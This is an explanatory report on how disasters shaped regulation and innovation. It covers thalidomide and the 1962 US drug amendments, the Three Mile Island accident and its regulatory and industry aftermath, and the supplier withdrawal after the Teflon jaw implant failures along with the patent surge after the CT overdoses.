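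Congress again had a reform bill at hand. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been investigating drug prices, but his proposals had stalled. After the news about thalidomide, Congress unanimously passed the Drug Amendments of 1962.

### A safety failure and a rule about effectiveness

The most important new requirement in the amendments was that a company prove its drug effective through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. This had little to do with what had gone wrong, because thalidomide did calm people. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that it would still have been on the market if it had cured leukaemia.

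The demand makes more sense as an answer to Kefauver's original question. A patient who buys a useless medicine wastes money whatever the price, and Seidman lists preventing that waste among the purposes of the 1962 rules.

In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) condemn the whole law because of the mismatch. They quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who believe thalidomide would have passed even under the new rules. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defects, and the trials in an average application were too small to catch such a rare effect in newborn babies.

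But the amendments also contained rules that were relevant to thalidomide. A company now had to show the FDA its animal test results and a plan for its human trials before giving a drug to anyone, and patients had to consent. The FDA's silence no longer counted as approval. These rules might not have exposed the danger to unborn children, but they would have made it much harder for a company to hand out 2.5 million tablets as an experiment. So Hooper and Henderson are right about the proof of effectiveness, but too dismissive of the other rules.

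In both cases, the poisoning opened what Kingdon calls a policy window, and Congress passed a bill it already had in draft. The 1938 law therefore included many provisions on cosmetics, food labels and apples that had nothing to do with the elixir. But Copeland and Chapman also had about eight months to write a clause that addressed the actual failure, and a larger bill to put it in. In 1962, the rule that most affected the industry came out of an argument about prices.

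### What the 1962 law cost

The number of new medicines fell sharply after 1962. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago-school economist, published the best-known estimate of the damage in 1973. He counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of about 60%.

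To work out how much of this the law had caused, Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes his method. Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when demand for medicine grows, as measured by things like the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He estimated that relationship from data for 1948 to 1962, used it to predict the number of new drugs after 1962, and attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

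Peltzman also estimated the law's effect on consumers in dollars. He reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales of a new drug should have dropped once doctors learned better. He compared demand just after a drug's launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to Seidman, he valued the savings on ineffective drugs at about $100 million a year. He put the losses from fewer new drugs and less information about them at $300 million to $400 million a year, and those from weaker competition at another $50 million. By these estimates, the law left consumers worse off by $250 million to $350 million a year.

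At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials objected first that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman knew this, and replied in effect that demand could explain the earlier fall but not the later one. His own figures show little sign of an earlier fall. The average was 42 a year in 1955–58 and 44 in 1959–62, though four-year averages could hide a drop at the end.

The officials also argued that the law had mainly stopped useless drugs, while important ones kept arriving at the same rate as before. Grabowski and his co-authors found little support for this. Experts disagree about which drugs are important, but most academic lists show a decline, as does at least one earlier FDA list. Expert ratings that Peltzman had collected suggested that fewer than one new drug in ten was ineffective, both before and after 1962.

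A stronger objection was that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and Germany, which did not have the American law. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, thought chemists had already made many of the easier discoveries. Peltzman could not answer this objection with his method, because he attributed to the law everything that demand did not explain.

Grabowski and colleagues therefore used Britain as a comparison, much as in the difference-in-differences method. Britain had a strong drug industry but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. Their figures for new drugs per dollar of research imply the following costs, in 1963 dollars:

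| Research spending per new drug discovered | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | $4.3 million | $2.5 million |
| 1966–70 | $25.6 million | $6.9 million |
| Increase | about sixfold | about threefold |

If the American cost had risen only as fast as the British one, it would have reached about $12 million. By this estimate, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and the rest of the increase had other causes. More detailed versions of the calculation gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

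Britain is an imperfect comparison. It began its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to satisfy American rules. Both would have raised British costs, so the true effect of the American law may be larger. But the British figures begin only in 1960, so nobody can check whether costs in the two countries had been rising at similar rates before the law changed.

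The comparison does help separate the effect of the law from the effect of the accident. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. He thought that fewer risky drugs would have gone into testing even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". But thalidomide had been on sale in Britain and harmed children there, so such caution should have been at least as strong among British companies, and it can hardly explain why American costs rose twice as much.

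Some of the delay came from the way the FDA applied the law. Seidman reports that between 1968 and 1972 the agency approved no new drugs for the heart and circulation, largely because one suspicious official blocked them. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had shown that many useful drugs reached British patients first, told the Senate in 1974 that the FDA had since improved markedly.

Congress had given officials little reason to approve drugs quickly. Schmidt said that the FDA could not find one hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising an approval were too frequent to count. A patient injured by a new drug can testify before a committee and appear in the newspapers. But when someone dies because a drug is still in testing or was never developed, the family usually never learns that such a drug was possible.

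## Three Mile Island and nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 changed how American companies run nuclear reactors. Orders for new reactors had already collapsed about four years earlier, so the accident mainly affected plants that were built or under construction. Their owners had to refit them under new rules, and they also set up a private body that still inspects every nuclear plant in the country.

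### The accident

Three Mile Island lies in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. It had two reactors, and the newer one, Unit 2, had been in commercial service for only three months. In this type of reactor, water flows past the hot uranium fuel under such high pressure that it does not boil. It then heats water in a separate loop, which boils, and the steam drives a turbine.

At about four in the morning on 28 March, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But uranium fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, at first about 6% as much as at full power. The second loop was no longer carrying that heat away, so the pressure around the fuel rose.

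A relief valve opened to let off steam. By then the pressure had reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room misled the operators, because it showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. They did not know that cooling water was pouring out of the reactor as steam.

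They also had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, because the designers expected the vessel always to be full. Instead they watched the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with the stuck valve at its top. Plenty of water in the pressurizer normally meant a full vessel. That morning, steam collecting in the vessel pushed water up towards the open valve, so the pressurizer looked full while the vessel emptied.

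The operators took the high reading to mean too much water. A pressurizer needs a cushion of steam to absorb surges in pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. So they cut back the emergency cooling water, which had begun to flow automatically. When the main coolant pumps started to shake, the operators switched them off. The water dropped below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core melted.

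After more than two hours, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected a leak, and the crew closed a second valve in the same pipe. John Ahearne, one of the NRC's five commissioners at the time of the accident, reports in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* (1986) that the loss of water stopped and the level in the core slowly rose. The containment building, a gas-tight shell around the reactor, kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

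About two million people lived close enough to receive some radiation. The NRC puts their average dose at 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. Even a person at the edge of the site would have received less than 100. Regulators cautiously assume that every small dose adds a little risk. On that assumption, the accident might cause about one extra cancer death among the two million, far too few for any study to detect.

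The accident was a near miss for the public, but Ahearne notes that it nearly bankrupted the operator, Metropolitan Edison, and its parent company. Ahearne expected the cleanup to cost more than $1 billion. Workers did not finish removing the fuel until 1990.

### Five days of alarm

Metropolitan Edison took 2 hours and 50 minutes to declare an emergency. When it telephoned the NRC at 7.10 that morning, it could not get through because the switchboard did not open until 7.45. The NRC's emergency centre consisted of two rooms. Ahearne recalls that its staff had no detailed information about the plant and no plan for whom to send there, and that their only link to the plant was a noisy telephone line.

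The company's spokesmen knew little more. A vice president said the accident was not serious, and another spokesman ruled out a meltdown. The NRC then announced that a meltdown was possible. On Friday, two days into the accident, Walter Cronkite of CBS spoke of "the ultimate risk of a meltdown" in a broadcast that Retro Report transcribed.

That day Governor Dick Thornburgh told people within ten miles to stay indoors, and advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Many others left because they no longer trusted what the company told them, according to Bowdoin College (2020). Officials feared that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. On Sunday engineers established that it could not, and President Carter toured the plant.

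Twelve days before the accident, American cinemas began showing *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar event. In it, a stuck gauge leads a reactor's operators to nearly uncover the core, and the company hides the danger. *Time* and *Newsweek* drew on the film in their coverage. The television networks gave about 40% of their evening news to the accident in its first week. In a *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents thought that such an accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is physically impossible in a power reactor.

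Before the accident, about 60% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants and about 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side, according to polls that the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected. Support recovered within a few months and then fell again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of coverage.

Nobody can say how much of this was due to the film. Earlier US reactor accidents, some of them fatal, had drawn far less attention. One difference is that by then the industry had assured the public that a serious accident could not happen at an American plant. A meltdown three months after a new reactor went into service was strong evidence against that assurance, so it had a high signal value.

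### The Kemeny Commission and the new rules

Carter asked John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead an inquiry. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 and found that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than equipment. Its members disagreed about whether to call for a halt to new construction, and in the end the commission did not call for one. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power.

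The commission also concluded that a plant's operator must always be responsible for the plant's safety. Ahearne says that neither the industry nor its regulators had ever directly settled this question. In his view, detailed federal rules had made managers complacent, so they neglected their own duties.

Meanwhile, the NRC temporarily stopped issuing operating licences. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* records four full-power licences in 1978, none in 1979 and two in 1980. The pause was expensive for companies with nearly finished reactors because they had to keep paying interest on their loans.

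New rules then required owners to improve their valves, cooling systems and control-room instruments, and to retrain their operators. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each plant and required regular emergency drills. Some changes met stubborn resistance. Ahearne found the talks about operators' qualifications the most frustrating of his time at the NRC. Better-qualified operators would have wanted higher pay, and the companies could not accept that an operator might earn more than a manager.

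The drills gave local governments unexpected power over new plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island could not get a licence for years because the county refused to take part in an emergency exercise. It received one in April 1989, but its owner closed it permanently two months later. This is probably the clearest case of a reactor lost because of a rule that came out of the accident, although the far worse disaster at Chernobyl in 1986 must have hardened local opposition.

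### Orders before and after 1979

If the accident had stopped the industry from growing, orders should have been healthy before it and weak afterwards. The Energy Information Administration gives these figures:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
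| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983 | 0 | 6 | 81 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 87 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974, only 13 in the next four years, and then none until at least 2003. Orders had therefore already slowed to a few a year before the 1979 accident, which could only have ended those. Even those few orders produced no reactors, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*).

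Cancellations did not rise sharply either, with 46 in the five years up to 1978 and 54 in the five years from 1979. By this count, 43% of all cancellations came before the accident, close to the 40% that Hultman and Koomey report.

The accident could still have caused some reactors to be cancelled. At the end of 1978, utilities had 125 on order or under construction without a full-power licence. They later finished 51, cancelled 71, and did neither with the other three. Utilities might have finished some of the 71 without the new rules and the delay, but these totals are not enough to tell how many.

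The collapse happened mainly because people were using less electricity than utilities had planned for. Until the early 1970s, demand had grown by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. Growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and by the late 1970s it was about 3% a year, a rate at which demand takes about 23 years to double. A company that had ordered a reactor in 1972 to meet the demand it expected in 1982 no longer needed it.

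Koomey and Hultman measure the surplus with the reserve margin, the capacity a utility has beyond its customers' peak demand. Utilities aim for 15% to 20%. The national margin reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. Interest rates peaked at about 20% around 1980, which was ruinous for anyone borrowing for ten years to build a plant. Many builders had also begun work with as little as a tenth of the design complete, and had to make expensive changes later. A 1978 federal law also made it possible for independent companies to compete with utilities in selling electricity.

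People involved at the time gave similar reasons. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, said around 1980 that utilities had found themselves "overcommitted" after the oil embargo. The association had a motive to blame the embargo rather than its members' reactors, but Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner with no such motive, also stressed weak demand in January 1980. A well-known history of the industry's decline by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, came out in 1978, the year before the accident.

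Poberejsky and Gex take the opposite view. They argue that the accident put an end to an official goal of 1,000 American reactors by 2000. They estimate that the world could have avoided some 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths if nuclear power had replaced fossil fuels. But utilities had ordered only 259 reactors by 1978, and at that year's rate they would have needed centuries to reach 1,000. The fleet also kept growing after the accident as utilities finished plants they had ordered years before. It went from 70 reactors in 1978 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and its capacity nearly doubled.

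### Building costs and the French comparison

The accident may have done more damage to the half-built reactors. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. This minimum rose steeply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. At the time of the accident in 1979, reactors begun in 1973 and 1974 were far enough along for new rules to require expensive rebuilding, while builders of later ones could still change the plans. The pattern is consistent with the accident having delayed construction, but Koomey and Hultman call it suggestive rather than conclusive, since weak demand also gave companies a reason to build slowly.

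Researchers disagree about how to measure the costs of building reactors. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), covers 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much faster in the United States than in most other countries, and had fallen in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. In the United States, costs were already rising steeply for reactors finished before the accident, and those finished after it cost even more.

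Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied the following year. They objected, among other things, that the study counted early demonstration reactors and used "overnight" costs. An overnight cost is what a plant would cost if it could be built in a night, so it leaves out interest. If a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, and the money is borrowed at 10% and spent evenly, the total comes to about $1.3 billion if construction takes five years and about $1.9 billion if it takes twelve.

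Neither measure isolates the effect of the accident. Overnight costs leave out the cost of delay, one of the main ways the new rules could have hurt a half-built plant. Total costs include it, but they also reflect the period's very high interest rates, which had other causes. Both sides agree that American costs were rising before 1979.

France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island. Its government had committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and a single state-owned utility built long series of nearly identical reactors, connecting more than 40 to the grid in the 1980s. The French public knew about the accident and supported nuclear power about as much as people in other countries did. But the French opponents of nuclear power had no large party behind them, and the utility had the government's backing and money, so alarm about the accident was not enough to stop construction.

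Costs also rose in France and, as Koomey and Hultman note, in Britain and West Germany, although none of these countries had had a comparable accident. American costs would therefore probably have kept rising without Three Mile Island, but it is harder to say how far. Lovering and her co-authors found a much milder increase in France, but France also had one builder and a few standard designs, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants to many different designs. The accident also had some effect in France, where engineers studied it and changed their own plants.

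### The industry's own inspectors

The owners of other reactors had good reason to fear another accident like this one. Metropolitan Edison's mistakes had led to refits, delays and lost public trust for them too. Federal law could add to their losses, because it required every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation after a serious accident at any plant.

In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every utility with a reactor joined. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the world's first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff had also served in the nuclear navy.

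One of INPO's first tasks was to collect reports of dangerous events at nuclear plants and send them to every plant. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. Their reactor was running at low power and they found the leak in about twenty minutes, so it did little harm. But nobody explained the danger to the crews at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake eighteen months later.

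INPO also inspects plants. A team of perhaps twenty people, some borrowed from other utilities, spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch the operators at work, review maintenance and training, and compare the plant with the industry's best practice, which is a higher standard than the legal minimum. They then grade the plant and report to the utility's chief executive. INPO keeps the reports and grades confidential, which encourages staff to admit problems but prevents outsiders from checking how strict the inspectors are.

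The grades matter because other chief executives learn them. At a yearly meeting in Atlanta, INPO's president presents the results to the heads of all the companies. Those with good plants are congratulated, while those with bad ones face colleagues whose business they are putting at risk. The utilities also have a financial reason to care about the grades, because they insure their plants through a company they own together and so pay for one another's losses. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums.

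*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, was the first detailed study of this system. Rees judges it a surprising success and calls it "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards.

Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of this pressure. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board of directors, and the top two executives left in 1988. Embarrassment alone had failed, and INPO got its way only after the regulator closed the plant. This matters for anyone who wants a similar body in another field, including researchers who look to nuclear safety regulation for lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance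 Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews their work.

### Did the plants run better?

The usual measure of reliability is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce running constantly at full power. The Energy Information Administration puts the national average at 64.5% in 1978. It fell to 54.4% in 1983 and did not pass its 1978 level until 1990, then rose to 90.3% by 2002. That year American utilities produced 35% more nuclear electricity than in 1990, with eight fewer reactors.

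Plants have to stop running during refits, so the poor figures of the 1980s don't prove that INPO and the new rules were useless. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, also shut down five reactors in 1985 under pressure from the regulator. They still count as operable in the statistics, which probably lowered the average by three or four percentage points.

INPO's figures show that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Much of the fall came in the 1980s, while the capacity factor was still low. A reactor shuts down automatically when its instruments detect a fault, so fewer shutdowns usually mean fewer faults.

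It is hard to tell what caused the improvement. Every plant belonged to INPO and had to follow the NRC's new rules, so there was no comparison group. Operators would also have learned from experience as their plants aged. In the late 1990s, owners closed several weak plants, which raised the industry average.

Competition probably explains part of the later improvement. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold nearly half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants ran. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes had raised operating performance by about 10%, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Most of the rise since the 1980s therefore had other causes, including INPO, the NRC and experience.

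A high capacity factor also doesn't guarantee safety, because a company can raise it by postponing an inspection. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that enforcement became stricter after the accident and then came under attack from Congress in the 1990s. In 2002, when the national average capacity factor reached its record, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The plant's operator had persuaded the NRC to let it delay the inspection by several weeks.

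### A half-life of two years

By 1986, Ahearne estimated that the accident's impact was halving about every two years. He suggested that this was because the interest of Congress and the press was halving about every year. At those rates, about an eighth of the impact and a sixty-fourth of the interest would remain after six years.

He did not say how he had measured either, and the estimate is best read as the impression of a well-placed official. It fits the willingness to do anything new, which faded, much better than it fits the changes already made. By his estimate, a reformer who needed two years to draft a proposal would have found Congress a quarter as interested as at the start. Resident inspectors, emergency drills and INPO lasted decades longer than the news coverage because they had staff, budgets and in some cases the force of law.

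### The restart of Unit 1

The other reactor on the island, Unit 1, was shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident and suffered no damage. It nevertheless stayed shut until 1985, then ran for another 34 years. Its owner, Exelon, announced in May 2017 that it would close the reactor (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022, *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*), and did so in 2019. The plant could not sell its electricity at a profit in a market full of cheap natural gas.

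Data centres have since changed the economics. In 2024 Constellation Energy, which had taken over Exelon's plants, agreed to restart Unit 1 and sell the power to Microsoft. *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* (Martucci, 2026) still listed the deal as in place in November 2026. Constellation has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center.

In June 2026 federal regulators let the company transfer to the reactor the right to feed 760 megawatts into the grid, which another of its plants had held (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). The company also has a federal loan of $1 billion. It still needed the NRC to approve changes to its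 licence, but said it was ahead of schedule and expected to produce 835 megawatts in 2027. It wants to run the reactor until 2034 at first, and later until 2054.

The government is also lending money to restart closed plants in Michigan and Iowa. All three shut down early, largely because their electricity was too expensive, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that the owners are not spending enough to protect these old plants against more extreme weather. As of October 2026, no commercial reactor was known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began.

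## Failed jaw implants, CT overdoses and what inventors did next

Three Mile Island left no unaffected American reactors for comparison. Medical devices are easier to study, because there are thousands of kinds and inventors patent many of them. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured how much invention in implants slowed after a jaw implant failed around 1990. Their companion study, the basis of the VoxEU article, measured how much invention in radiation safety sped up after hospitals overdosed patients during CT scans.

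### The jaw implants

A small disc cushions the joint between the jaw and the skull. When it wears out, chewing or even yawning can cause severe pain. In 1983 the Houston company Vitek got permission to sell an artificial disc made from Teflon and a spongy material invented by its founder, the chemical engineer Charles Homsy.

Vitek could sell the disc without proving it was safe, because a 1976 law let a company sell a new device if the FDA agreed that it was equivalent to an older one. According to the FDA's *TMJ Implants* (2001), Vitek compared its disc to the silicone sheeting that surgeons already put in jaws, and the agency accepted the comparison.

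The Los Angeles Times' *TMJ Victims Blame Teflon Jaw Implants for Much Pain and Suffering* (1994) describes how the discs crumbled under the pressure of the jaw into tiny grains of Teflon, which the body cannot break down. The body attacked the grains, and the inflammation could continue even after surgeons had removed the disc. Some patients could only swallow liquids, and one had 22 operations. Homsy blamed poor surgery and patients who ignored instructions. One surgeon, a defence witness, reported that 126 of the 259 patients at his practice were doing well with their discs. But the FDA thought all the discs would probably disintegrate to some extent.

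Vitek, which had sold about 26,000 of the discs, withdrew them in 1988 and filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. The bankruptcy left $22 million for 2,300 claimants, an average of less than $10,000 each, and Homsy had moved to Switzerland. Patients therefore turned to a richer defendant, DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon.

### DuPont's withdrawal

Each disc contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so 26,000 discs would have brought the company about $1,300. Galasso and Luo put its total revenue from jaw implants at a few thousand dollars. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers, puts it at less than $100, which is probably too low.

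Patients and their spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. Over ten years, the company spent more than $40 million fighting them, or about $1,500 for every disc Vitek sold.

DuPont nearly always won in court. American courts generally hold that a company selling an ordinary material in bulk is not responsible for what another company makes from it, because the seller would otherwise need an expert on every product its customers make. But an Oregon court awarded one patient $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn consumers, according to The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter. DuPont said it would appeal, and the award evidently did not stand, because in 1998 the House Judiciary Committee could not find any final judgment against a supplier.

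Even so, DuPont wrote to its customers on 15 January 1993 that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year. The Gray Sheet's *DuPont Discontinuing Sale of Raw Materials to Makers of Permanent Implants* quotes DuPont's reason, the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped supplying them in 1992, amid similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

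Galasso and Luo explain such decisions with a simple model. Suppose the most that implant makers will pay for the material in one implant is spread evenly between zero and $1. A supplier with no legal risk earns most by charging 50 cents. If it expects lawsuits to cost 40 cents per implant, it earns most by charging 70 cents and selling to fewer makers. Once the expected cost passes $1, no maker will pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves. The real suppliers lost almost nothing by leaving, since implants brought in only about 0.005% as much revenue as the other markets for their polymers.

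### The fall in implant patents

To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo collected 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts patents into narrow subclasses, such as artificial vocal cords. Galasso and Luo used a computer program to search the text of each patent for signs that it concerned an implant. They classed a subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80% of its patents showed such signs, and used the remaining subclasses as the comparison group.

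The study leaves out jaw and breast implants, where invention might have fallen simply because the products had failed. It therefore measures what happened to other implants, such as heart valves and artificial hips.

If implant subclasses had kept pace with the others after 1990, they would have averaged 1.54 patents a year each. They averaged 0.56 fewer, or 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Companies of every size patented less, though the six largest cut back less than the others, perhaps because they could afford to insure their suppliers. Applications to the FDA to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in the preferred estimate.

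The withdrawal of suppliers is one of several possible causes. Patients might have lost faith in implants, but hospital records show no relative drop in operations that used them. Implant makers might also have feared being sued themselves. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced the same courts when they sold implants in the United States but could more easily buy materials elsewhere. American companies' implant patents fell significantly relative to those of foreign companies, which suggests that supply mattered.

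Implant makers told the Senate in 1994 that they were spending money to secure materials for existing products instead of developing new ones. They were also asking Congress to protect their suppliers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

The timing fits less well. Implant patents started to fall in 1990, two years before the Dow companies left and three years before DuPont's letter. By 1995 the gap was four times as large as in 1990, as one would expect if suppliers left one after another. But these withdrawals can't explain the early fall unless inventors expected them. Some of that early fall may reflect implant makers' fear of being sued.

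Polymer research did not suffer, as patents on the kinds of polymer used in implants held steady, even at DuPont. Much of the damage fell on companies that had never made a jaw implant. This is a shared loss, meaning harm to firms in an industry other than the one that caused the accident.

### The 1998 law

Bills to protect suppliers failed in 1992 and 1994, and President Clinton vetoed a broader one in 1996. The *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* finally became law that August, eight years after Vitek's bankruptcy. Under the act, a patient can hold a supplier liable only if the supplier:

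- made the implant
- sold the implant
- delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications

Courts can dismiss other claims early, before the costly exchange of evidence. If a trial against the implant maker then suggests the supplier was negligent, the court can bring the supplier back into the case. The act does not cover claims about silicone gel in breast implants.

Suppliers had been winning these cases anyway, so the law's main effect was to make winning cheaper.

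Five members of the House Judiciary Committee opposed the bill. They argued that there was no shortage, because the 1997 register of medical devices still listed several makers of almost every implant that was supposedly running out. But companies had stockpiled materials for the products they already sold, so the availability of existing implants is weak evidence about the supply of new ones. The members also pointed out, more persuasively, that the bill could protect a supplier that knew its material was dangerous.

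Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply in the first year. Implant patenting, relative to other devices, returned to its earlier level four or five years after the act. Galasso and Luo consider this suggestive evidence at best that the act helped, since implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance. Patenting did not then rise above its earlier level, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

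### The CT overdoses

A CT scaner combines X-rays taken from many angles into an image of the inside of the body. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles changed the settings on its scanner to get a better view of blood flow in the brain. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure* reports that over 18 months, 206 patients received doses of 3 to 4 gray to the head instead of the expected maximum of 0.5 gray. The hospital found out in August 2009, when a patient complained of patchy hair loss (AuntMinnie).

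The FDA warned other hospitals that October. Its *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) reported about 385 overdosed patients at six hospitals. The scanners, made by GE and Toshiba, did not overdose anyone when hospitals followed the makers' specifications. The FDA found no violations by either company, but asked the industry for clearer instructions and for software to prevent accidental overdoses.

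The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on medical radiation in two years. Patients sued Cedars-Sinai and GE, according to OncLive. Members of Congress held a hearing in February 2010 and discussed a bill to require certificates for people who operate such machines. The bill had 134 sponsors from both parties, but Congress never passed it.

Public opinion changed even though the law did not. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients thought that CT scans raised their lifetime risk of cancer. In a different survey in 2010, 25% did.

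### The rise in safety patents

For the CT study, Galasso and Luo read the patent office's descriptions of 140 subclasses for X-ray machines, CT scanners and similar devices. They picked out eight that dealt with reducing radiation risk, for example by shielding the patient, controlling the exposure or detecting faults. The other 132 served as the comparison. The table shows the average number of patents per subclass per year in both studies:

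| | Expected without the accident | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants, from 1990 | 1.54 | 0.98 | −36% |
| Radiation safety, from 2010 | 1.63 | 3.41 | about +110% |

The second figure is rough because the eight subclasses contain only 234 patents. Based on the study's standard error, the true increase could be anywhere from about 10% to 200%. The estimate may also be too high, because companies could have moved engineers to safety from other features, such as picture quality, which would have reduced patents in the comparison group. With more distant comparison groups, such as ultrasound machines or implants, the estimated rise was between 36% and 87%.

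Makers added some simple safety features, such as displays of the dose and alarms that went off if an operator set it too high. Other features changed how the scanner produced its picture. For 30 years, scanners had calculated the picture in a single pass, which was fast but needed a lot of radiation to produce a clear result. Engineers had known since the 1970s that a computer could instead start with a guess and improve it step by step. This could cut the dose by up to 90%, but a single slice originally took 45 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers had made the idea more practical by 2010, when GE and Siemens began to offer it.

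Hospitals were willing to pay for these features. After 2010, high-radiation scans of older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, fell by about 20% relative to other scans. But hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Cedars-Sinai's chief executive had asked the FDA for dose displays, alarms and password protection soon after the overdoses came to light. An industry insider told Galasso and Luo that makers had worked on dose control before, but doctors had mostly wanted to "see more stuff".

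### Why the results differ

After the overdoses, doctors and hospitals feared radiation but still needed CT scans, so they valued safer scanners more than before, and scanner makers could sell them. GE, whose machines had been involved in the overdoses, was one of the first companies to profit from this demand.

DuPont had no such opportunity. It did not design implants, and even a perfect implant would have earned it only a few cents. It could avoid nearly all the risk by giving up a tiny market. Implant makers had more reason to design safer products, but they could not build them without materials.

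The model in the CT study predicts that alarm will increase invention overall only if engineers can still make the product much safer. Scanner makers could revive an old method for lowering the dose. Without a practical way to do that, hospitals might have ordered fewer scans and bought fewer machines.

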